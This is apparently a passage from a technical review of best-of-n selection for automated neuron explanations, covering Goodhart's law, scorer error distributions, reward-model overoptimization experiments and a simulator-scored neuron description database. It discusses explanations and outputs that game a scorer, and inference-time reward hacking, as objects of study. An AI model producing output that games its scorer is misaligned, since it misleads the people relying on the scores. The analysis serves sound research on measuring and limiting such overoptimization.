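This formula depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect the result. Expected fidelity can fall as n grows only if Q(u) falls somewhere, and where it falls determines which values of n are at risk. Gui and colleagues show that if two Q curves differ only in the top share δ of candidates, their expected fidelities differ by at most the full range of fidelity times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. If explanations that game the scorer make up 0.1 percent of the output, they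 can lower expected fidelity by at most 6 percent of that range at n = 64, but by up to 63 percent at n = 1,000. A test on small pools therefore cannot show that a much larger n is safe.

Fidelity can have more than one peak as n grows, although most discussions assume a single one. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of fidelity against n has no more turning points than Q(u). Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a stronger result, that there is at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this can't hold in general. Suppose fidelity is 0 for the lower-scoring half of candidates, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 for nearly all of the top percent, and 1 again for the top 0.001 percent. Expected fidelity is then 0.49 at n = 1, 0.92 at n = 7, 0.01 at n = 500 and almost 1 at n = 1,000,000. The second rise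 is of little practical use because it requires so many candidates, but it shows that a single peak is an assumption about the scorer.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the mixture, the gaming explanations form a separate group. Fidelity can also return to its starting level when all candidates draw their errors from one distribution, if that distribution produces extreme values often enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a score that equals fidelity plus error. As the score threshold rises, the average fidelity of the candidates above it approaches the average of all candidates, under these conditions:

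- The error is independent of fidelity.
- Fidelity has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed. The chance that two independent errors add up to more than a high value t approaches twice the chance that a single one exceeds t. In other words, a very large total nearly always comes from one extreme error.
- Fidelity has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some power p above 1, tᵖ times the chance that fidelity exceeds t, divided by the chance that the error exceeds t, goes to zero as t grows.

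Any fidelity measure with a fixed maximum meets both conditions on fidelity. The theorem covers keeping every candidate above a threshold, but Gui and colleagues prove a counterpart for best-of-n when fidelity is bounded and error is independent.

An example with two fidelity levels shows why the tail matters. Half the candidates have fidelity 1 and half have fidelity 0. A candidate that scores 10 has either fidelity 1 and an error of 9, or fidelity 0 and an error of 10, and which is more likely depends on which error is more common. The table gives the chance that a candidate with a given score has fidelity 1.

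| Distribution of the error | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a high score is strong evidence of fidelity. With Laplace errors, each unit increase in the error makes it rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no information. Student's t has a heavy tail, so an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99. An explanation that scores 100 then has close to a 50 percent chance of having fidelity 1, about the same as a random pick.

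These results all describe the limit of very large n, which may lie far beyond any n in use. Gui and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 candidates at six strengths of correlation between score and true value. When the errors were t-distributed with 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, the selected candidate's true value started to fall at all six strengths. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

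Heavy-tailed error is probably not the main danger for explanation scorers. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, which suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. The usual scores for explanations, such as correlations and accuracies, have a fixed maximum, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their result in training with a KL penalty. A bound doesn't protect best-of-n selection in the same way, because squeezing the scores into a fixed range leaves their order, and so the winner, unchanged.

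### Errors that depend on fidelity

The condition most likely to fail is independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of fidelity, but unlimited selection brings only a limited gain. Fidelity is standard normal. Candidates with fidelity between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Nearly all the highest scores belong to candidates from that middle range with large positive errors, so their average fidelity cannot exceed 1. The limit works out at 1, although Kwa and colleagues give it as zero. With independent light-tailed errors, average fidelity would grow without limit. Gui and colleagues show that selection can do worse than choosing at random. If normal errors are most variable at one level of fidelity, the winner's fidelity converges to that level, even if it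 is low.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a version with two groups, correct and incorrect answers, each with normally distributed scores. Correct answers have the higher mean, but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation. Best-of-n improves at first and then deteriorates, because the highest score in each group grows in proportion to that group's standard deviation. The two maxima draw level at roughly

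n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. This is only a rough guide, because the formula uses √(2 ln n) for the expected maximum and ignores how the candidates divide between the groups. With the exact m(n) and n candidates in each group, the expected maxima are equal at about n = 27.

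Unfaithful explanations could plausibly vary more in score than faithful ones. Many of them predict nothing and score near zero, but one that leaks the answer, or quotes a word that happens to appear in the scoring texts, can score near the top. Yano and colleagues also show that pairwise accuracy cannot detect the problem. Whether n = 2 beats n = 1 depends only on how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, while the result at large n depends on the upper tails of the score distributions. A reward model can therefore pass a pairwise benchmark and still select badly from 64 candidates.

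El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In their analysis, the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs. This rule can reverse when the error is not independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the size of the error depends on the true value and a lighter tail makes the true value collapse sooner. A plot of the scorer's error distribution is therefore not enough to establish safety. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true value, rather than heavy tails, best explains the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

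### KL divergence and the effective number of candidates

KL divergence measures selection and training on the same scale, and in training a KL penalty often limits how far a model may move. For best-of-n, the standard formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n. It follows from the winner's quantile u, which has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this density, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/n.

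| n | KL divergence in nats | Largest possible gain in fidelity | Gain with a perfect scorer, m(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |

The third column uses a bound from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). If fidelity is normal with standard deviation σ, a procedure that moves the output distribution by K nats can raise average fidelity by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-n achieves more than 90 percent of this limit with a perfect scorer and about 65 percent with r = 0.7.

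The formula is exact only if the winner's quantile can take any value between 0 and 1, which means that no two candidates are ever identical or tied. An explainer that writes text has a finite number of possible outputs. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for such a model the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. If no single output has a probability above δ, the true value is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the bound, so the formula is close when n²δ is much less than 1. When outputs repeat often, the formula can be far too high. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing. With L equally likely outputs, the true value levels off once n is around L.

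Short explanations often repeat the same idea in different words. "Legal clauses" and "clauses in legal documents" make the same prediction, so a scorer should give them nearly the same score. The number of samples therefore overstates how many distinct candidates there are to choose from. Suppose an explainer's outputs express ten equally likely ideas about a feature and otherwise vary only in wording. Then 25 samples will include about nine of the ideas, so the effective n is about 9, and the winner's expected score is about 1.5 standard deviations above average instead of the 1.97 expected if all 25 ideas were distinct. By n = 64 almost all ten ideas have appeared, and further sampling adds only new wordings. The KL divergence measured on the texts can keep rising, because each new wording counts as a new output.

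This repetition reduces the benefit of a larger n more than the risk. A gaming explanation with a 1 percent chance per sample still has a 47 percent chance of appearing in 64 samples, however repetitive the others are. Repetition protects against gaming only if it keeps gaming explanations out of the samples. If the ordinary explanations in the earlier mixture come from only ten ideas, expected fidelity at n = 64 falls from 0.41 to 0.37.

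### How far the normal model can be trusted

The normal model has no upper limit, so it can predict impossibly high fidelity. The five scores for neuron L31/N8883, described earlier, have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.35. With these values, the model predicts a winning score of 1.14 at n = 100, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Four of the five descriptions were poor and one was good, so the chance of finding at least one good description is a better guide for this neuron.

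A correlation calculated over many features is also the wrong measure of r, because best-of-n compares candidates for the same feature, and the overall correlation partly reflects that some features are easier to explain than others. Suppose that 70 percent of the variance in both score and fidelity comes from how easy the feature is to explain, and that the remaining variation in score is unrelated to the remaining variation in fidelity. The overall correlation is then 0.7, but the correlation among candidates for any one feature is zero, so selection doesn't improve fidelity at any n. The winning score at n = 64 is still 1.28 standard deviations above average.

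Even a correlation measured within features will differ between features. If half the features have r = 0.9 and half have r = 0.5, the average gain is the same as if all had r = 0.7, but at n = 64 the gain is 2.11 for the first half and 1.17 for the second. If r is negative for a feature, every increase in n makes the selected explanation worse on average. An average over features can therefore support a choice of n for a whole database, but it doesn't show that any particular entry is reliable.

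Finally, r among all candidates may differ from r among the top ones. *Test-Time Personalization*, a 2026 paper on choosing responses for individual users, derives the gain from the correlation but warns that selection works in the upper tail, where the effective correlation is lower. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that, in training, overoptimization comes mainly from a reward model's errors on high-quality outputs, and that performance can look acceptable at a small KL divergence before it collapses at a larger one.

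Because the top scores cover only a narrow range, their correlation with fidelity can be lower even when selecting for higher scores still improves fidelity. In the normal model with r = 0.7, the correlation among the top tenth of scores is only 0.37, yet expected fidelity still rises as 0.7·m(n). The average fidelity of the top-scoring candidates is more informative. If it is lower than that of the candidates just below them, increasing n will eventually reduce expected fidelity. If it is lower than the average of all candidates, a large enough n will do worse than a random pick.

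Gui and colleagues made this comparison on public pools of 32 responses per prompt, for 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In 59 of them, the top eighth of responses by score were correct at least as often as the average response. The other six were all in code generation. With one of these six reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32, and three others lowered accuracy as soon as n exceeded 1. The responses were checkable answers rather than explanations, and pools of 32 could not reveal failures that appear only at a larger n.

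## What reward-model experiments found as optimization increased

Finding a failure that appears only at a large n requires very large pools and a quality rating for every output in them. Human ratings on that scale are too expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. Their experiments, on chatbot responses to instructions, became the baseline for later research on overoptimization.

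### The gold-model method

Gao and colleagues call the stand-in a "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its scores as the truth. A GPT-3 model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score counted as the better one. The researchers held out 10 percent of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which response had the higher gold score. To test optimization, they sampled n responses to a prompt, selected the one with the highest proxy score and looked up its gold score. In an explanation pipeline, the proxy corresponds to the scorer and the gold score to fidelity.

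The table follows one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

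The gold score goes up and down here, and a smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as rating the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

### The best-of-n curve and its peak

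For best-of-n, the average gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is measured from the average response without selection. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. When d is small, the gain is close to αd. The loss, βd², grows faster and eventually outweighs it.

The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the curve peaks at a height of α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence.

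If α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for illustration, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at n = 147.

| n | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

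The peak is very flat. Any n from 16 to about 3,000 gives at least roughly 90 percent of the maximum quality, so a moderate error in choosing n reduces quality only slightly. But the proxy score keeps rising over that whole range, so the winner at n = 3,000 scores much higher than the winner at n = 16 even though the two are equally good.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. The formula therefore predicts the quality of the selected answer, but not the gap between its proxy and gold scores.

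### Proxy size, data and reinforcement learning

Larger proxies withstood more selection. With the amount of training data fixed, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. A lower β makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger d. In the example above, halving β with α unchanged would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4, or an n of about 24 million. With a good enough proxy, the decline can begin at a larger n than anyone would use.

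More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although α and β followed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. Guessing gives an error of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Averaged over proxy sizes, the error was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

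The size of the model that generated the responses mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its responses were better to begin with. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This comparison covers only two sizes.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), with its own coefficients. It needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the responses and to overoptimize them. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from the same year, reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. Because the two methods overoptimize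 at different divergences, one that was safe in reinforcement learning can't be converted into a safe n.

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores than at equal KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, and its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

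### Later tests of the 2022 results

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and n up to 12,500. In some runs they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. They reproduced the general pattern, and with noisy labels, even optimizing the average score of five proxies led to overoptimization. Generating and scoring the responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 processors, which helps explain why few studies use such a large n.

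The exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Quality again rose and then fell. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

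Newer scorers are often language models that compare two texts and write a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on short stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set, but judges that answered directly produced the higher peak gold score in seven of eight comparisons when used to train a story-writing model. Higher accuracy did not always produce a better writer within a single judge's training either, as a version with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3 percent.

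This experiment used training rather than best-of-n. The gold model was also a direct-answer judge from the same model family, so it may have favored the judges most like it. A different judge preferred the stories from the direct-answer side in only 42 of 80 pairs. In one setting, 94 percent of that side's best-rated stories began with the same line. Even so, accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to choose a scorer, because optimization changes the texts the scorer has to judge.

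### How much selection the data can support

Aouad and colleagues worked out the missing relation to data in September 2026. Under their law, the best achievable gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget. If K is the smaller term, selecting harder helps. Once log M is the smaller term, only more data helps.

Their theory represents responses as a large set of items with independent, normally distributed gold scores of standard deviation σ. Each item is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M items, on average no more than 2pM of the items compared are suitable. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum over the items compared. Combining this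 limit with the one set by the KL budget gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. They take about √(2M) items and compare every pair, which uses the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. Selecting the best suitable item then gains about σ√(2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))}) when both terms are large. Taking the square root of M only halves its logarithm, so the two bounds are within a factor of √2 of each other. Random labeling errors change the constants for finite data but not the form of the law.

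These bounds describe how the gain grows but are too loose for choosing n. If M is 300,000 and p is 0.01, the achievable gain stops growing when K reaches 2.0 nats (n of about 20), while the upper limit stops growing at 8.7 nats (n of about 16,000). In practice, p is also unknown, since it is a simplified measure of how informative comparisons on one prompt are about another.

The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n they tried, and they fitted a + b·f(M) to ten such peaks. The table gives R²,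 the share of the variation that each choice of f explains.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With error-free labels, the √(log M) fit also reached 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy and 0.972 for the 4B proxy. The noisy data had about a third of its labels changed, and the fits to it fall below the 97 to 99 percent range in the paper's abstract. The results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

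The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. Statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, but not for the smallest. Either way, returns diminish quickly. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, √(log M) grows by only 40 percent. Adding comparisons also meant adding prompts, so the experiments don't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts.

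### Where the two laws agree

In both laws, the gold score initially grows in proportion to √K, because d is √K and the 2022 formula is close to αd when d is small. At larger budgets, the 2022 curve peaks and then falls, while the 2026 law levels off. The two laws are compatible because the 2026 law describes the best result within a budget, and an optimizer can leave part of the budget unused.

The 2026 law therefore does not describe the decline that results from selecting too hard, or predict the gap between proxy and gold scores. The proof that the gain is achievable uses an ideal proxy whose score equals the expected gold score given the data, so the candidates it selects have no gap on average. Real proxies do not have this property, and Aouad and colleagues needed gold scores to find the best n for each of theirs.

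Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning from data sets of fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but the 2026 fits, which start at 600, show little sign of such a threshold. The newer proxies started from much stronger pretrained models, which may explain the difference.

### What carries over to explanations

None of these experiments involved scoring explanations of a model's internals, so extending their results to such explanations is an inference. The inference is strongest when the judge is given only the explanation's text, because the reward models also scored only text.

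Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that selection by a model judge can barely improve correctness even when n is small. A small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them without running the code. Without selection, the share of solutions it accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When it chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

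Other text-only judges do better. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), selection by language-model judges improved answers by 7.8 points at n = 4 and 17.2 points at n = 40, though the grader was a separate, larger language model that may share some of the judges' errors. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports an intermediate case, in which a judge achieved 21 percent of the gain from perfect best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Given the within-prompt correlation, the normal model described earlier predicts 27 percent of the gain, and frequent ties in the judge's scores probably explain some of the shortfall.

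A simulator's predictions must match the neuron's recorded activations, which provide evidence that these judges lack. An unusual or persuasive description therefore scores higher only if it leads to better predictions. This should weaken the decline after the peak or move it to a larger n. Zhou's results give some indirect support. When an 8-billion-parameter judge had to write its own solution before assessing the candidates, the difference at n = 16 fell from 38 to 23 points. For the small judge, it rose from 59 to 64 because most of its own solutions were wrong. Recorded activations are better evidence than a judge's own attempt because they come directly from the model being explained.

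Selecting explanations with a simulator can still overfit to the scoring excerpts. Gao and colleagues regard this kind of overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. The 2026 law doesn't give the number of excerpts needed, because M is the number of preference comparisons used to train a scorer, not the number of texts used to test one explanation.

Explanation pipelines also use a much smaller n than most of these experiments. Best-of-25 corresponds to 2.3 nats, where the invented curve above has reached 94 percent of its peak and is still rising. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on mathematics problems, and none of the eight curves for models that received both the question and the answer showed a statistically clear decline by n = 256. A small n is therefore a reason to expect little harm from selection, but the location of the peak depends on the scorer, and with a poor scorer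 the curve can peak within a few samples.

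## Selecting neuron descriptions with a trained simulator

Choi and colleagues chose among only 25 descriptions at a time, but they did this for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each neuron got separate descriptions for its positive and negative activations. One neuron, for example, has its lowest values on text about the Pacific Northwest and its highest on phrases such as "east coast". In all, they ranked about 23 million descriptions and published about 900,000, at a cost of roughly $21,000.

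### Varied prompts and pooled scores

Choi and colleagues combined a million chat conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text, and split the data into three equal parts for writing descriptions, scoring them and later checks. They varied the excerpts and the worked example in each prompt, and also tested other prompt designs. Marking the strongly activating tokens with brackets gave higher scores than the format Bills and colleagues had used, which listed a number after every token. Adding more worked examples lowered the scores at every n, as did asking the explainer to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the descriptions less varied, though they note that this can't explain the lower score at n = 1. They compared all these prompts by simulation score, so some selection had taken place before the explainer wrote any of the 25 candidates. The effect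 of this earlier selection is probably small because there were so few prompts to choose from.

The score is a single correlation over all the tokens in the 25 scoring excerpts, up to about 2,400 tokens. Most inactive tokens come from the same excerpts as the active ones, so a description scores well mainly by picking out the right words within texts that activate the neuron. Only the five random excerpts test whether it wrongly predicts activity in other texts.

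### A second simulator trained on the first one's winners

Prompting a large model to act as the simulator was too slow for 23 million descriptions, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ideally, the training data would pair each excerpt with an accurate description, but they were still trying to produce accurate descriptions, so they trained in two stages.

They trained the first simulator on about 105,000 examples from about 2,100 neurons. Each example paired a scoring excerpt with a random description from that neuron's pool. They then used this simulator to rank descriptions of 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained a second simulator on about 20,000 examples built from the top-ranked descriptions. They used the second simulator for all later ranking.

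| Result | Descriptions used to make it | Model that ranked them |
|---|---|---|
| First simulator | Random picks for about 2,100 neurons | None |
| Second simulator | Winners for 2,000 newly sampled neurons | First simulator |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini explainer | Best of 50 for 2,000 neurons | Second simulator |
| Published database | Best of 25 from that explainer, for all neurons | Second simulator |
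| Fine-tuned Llama explainer | Database winners for 8,000 neurons | Second simulator |

This arrangement can reinforce a scorer's errors. Suppose that GPT-4o-mini often writes "technical terms" for neurons that respond to punctuation in code. The first simulator would learn to predict activity on brackets and semicolons whenever a description contains that phrase. Descriptions with the phrase would be selected for such neurons, and the second simulator would learn the association from a larger share of its examples. An explainer trained on the descriptions selected with the second simulator would use the phrase even more often. The simulators' predictions would be correct, but a person who read "technical terms" would look for the wrong words.

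The loop has a safeguard, because both simulators learned to predict the neurons' true activations and the first simulator only determined which descriptions the second was trained on. An error can therefore persist only if the description's wording correlates with a pattern of activity across many neurons. This should remove arbitrary errors, but not a code like the one in the example, which would also work on new text.

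*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models as explainer and simulator, because a shared misunderstanding or an uninterpretable code could otherwise earn a high score. Choi and colleagues started with two different models, but training the simulator on the explainer's descriptions removed part of that separation. Their simulator is also a fine-tuned copy of the model they were explaining, so it may compute something close to the neuron's own activation while processing an excerpt. A description might then help it retrieve this value without telling a reader much. This is only a possibility, and most of the neurons the simulator scored were not in its training data.

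A scorer can also keep a correct description from being selected. At first, the simulator could not score descriptions that mentioned the special tokens marking the start of a text or of a speaker's turn. Choi and colleagues added new tokens to the simulator's vocabulary to fix this.

Training an explainer on winning explanations, known as distillation, strengthens the selection. If the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had imitated the best-of-50 winners perfectly, one sample from it would have been equivalent to a best-of-50 selection, and best-of-25 on its output to best-of-1,250. The one-in-10,000 gaming explanation from the earlier example could then win 12 percent of the time instead of 0.25 percent. The measured effect was much smaller than this limit.

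### The power law

Choi and colleagues measured how the winner's average score rises with n, using 2,000 random neurons and the original GPT-4o-mini explainer. The average follows a power law that levels off at a ceiling, which can be written as

average score = a − b·n⁻ᶜ,

where a is the ceiling, b is the distance below it at n = 1, and c determines how quickly that distance shrinks. They fitted the curve to values of n up to 25, and it correctly predicted the scores from there up to 50.

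A score with a maximum often produces a curve like this. Let M be the highest score any description of a neuron can get, and suppose the chance of a candidate scoring within x of M is C·xᵍ when x is small. The best of n candidates then falls short of M by roughly (1/(C·n))^(1/g), so c is 1/g. If g is 2, quadrupling n halves this shortfall. M and g differ between neurons, so the curve can fit an average over neurons only approximately.

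This argument holds whatever the score measures. Choi and colleagues calculated the curve with the same simulator and excerpts they used to choose the winning descriptions. The curve therefore includes any gain from overfitting to those excerpts or from errors in the simulator, so it is not an independent measure of fidelity. If descriptions that game the score won more often as n grew, as in the earlier mixture, the average score would still rise smoothly.

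The same limitation applies to the distillation results. With 50 samples, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini explainer scores as high as the original explainer would with about 150. The published check of the power law stops at 50 samples, so the figure of 150 is probably an extrapolation. Distillation tripled the effective number of samples, whereas perfect imitation would have multiplied it by 50. Fine-tuning Llama on the database winners gave a further, much smaller improvement.

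The fitted ceilings are also higher for the fine-tuned explainers than for the explainers they learned from. Selection alone can't raise the ceiling, because the original explainer could have written every selected description. Either the fine-tuned explainers write descriptions that the original almost never would, or a fit to n ≤ 25 estimates the ceiling poorly. New descriptions might be more accurate or might just suit the simulator better, and we can't tell which from the score.

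### Fresh text and a second simulator

Choi and colleagues made two partial checks. In the first, the rescoring on fresh text described earlier, the scores of 100 winning descriptions differed by only 0.04 on average. They did not rescore the whole database because of the compute required, which they estimated at 116 GPU hours. But the simulation needed for selection had taken 2,891 GPU hours and cost $5,174, so at the same hourly rate the rescoring would have added about $200.

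Even if scores differ little on fresh text, repeating the whole procedure might give a different result. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored about 250 sparse autoencoder features per model on several random draws of activating texts, with a new explanation for each draw. Stable differences between features accounted for almost none of the variation in simulation scores in either model, and the ten highest-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest in another.

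When van der Ben and colleagues kept the texts fixed and only paraphrased the explanation, the share rose to 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other, so the wording was not the main cause. Their text collections were small, each with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. Choi and colleagues kept the description fixed and took the strongest excerpts from a far larger collection, which should make their scores steadier. Average scores varied much less than the scores of individual features, so an average over 2,000 neurons, as in the power law, is more dependable than the score of any one description in the database.

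The second check compared the automated descriptions with human ones. Four people wrote trial descriptions, and Choi and colleagues chose the person whose descriptions consistently scored highest, a coauthor. This expert described 100 random neurons using the same excerpts as the explainer, spending 3.6 minutes per neuron. The expert could see the simulator's score and revise a description to raise it, and tried three descriptions per neuron on average. For both the expert and the explainer, the description with the highest selection score was then evaluated on the unused third part of the text.

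Choi and colleagues scored these descriptions with both the trained simulator used to select them and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted but did not fine-tune.

| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where the automated description won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automated descriptions also scored higher than the human ones with the prompted simulator, which had not learned from the explainer's descriptions. Their lead is about 11 percent of the human score in both rows, so patterns that the trained simulator learned in fine-tuning can't fully explain it. On at least ten neurons, however, the automated description scored higher only with the trained simulator. Both simulators' scores used the same excerpts and the same kind of correlation, so neither could show an error at moderate activations or a missing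 effect on the model's output.

The human descriptions are not an independent standard either, because the expert also selected and revised them for the trained simulator's score. This helps the human descriptions in the first row of the table, so the automated descriptions' lead in score is more impressive. But it makes the human descriptions less useful as evidence of fidelity, since they may contain wording that suits the simulator. When Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts investigated features without trying to raise the score, their descriptions scored far below the automated ones.

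The explainer also had 25 attempts, while the expert had 3. In the normal model, the best of 25 candidates scores 1.1 standard deviations higher than the best of 3, so the explainer could have won without writing better descriptions on average. This comparison is rough because the expert's attempts were revisions, not independent samples. The check also covers only one value of n. Scoring the winners with the prompted simulator at several values of n would have shown whether more selection kept helping.

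Choi and colleagues also found, with both simulators, that neurons with high-scoring human descriptions tended to have high-scoring automated ones. They took this as a good sign that people and the simulator agree on which neurons are hard to describe, but not as proof that the simulator rates descriptions as people would. Best-of-n depends on how well the simulator ranks descriptions of the same neuron, which this comparison across neurons does not test.

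Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn uninterpretable patterns. To counter this, they suggest collecting the activations that a person would predict from each description and training the simulator on those. In the earlier example, this would penalise the description "technical terms", because a person would not predict from it that the neuron activates on brackets.

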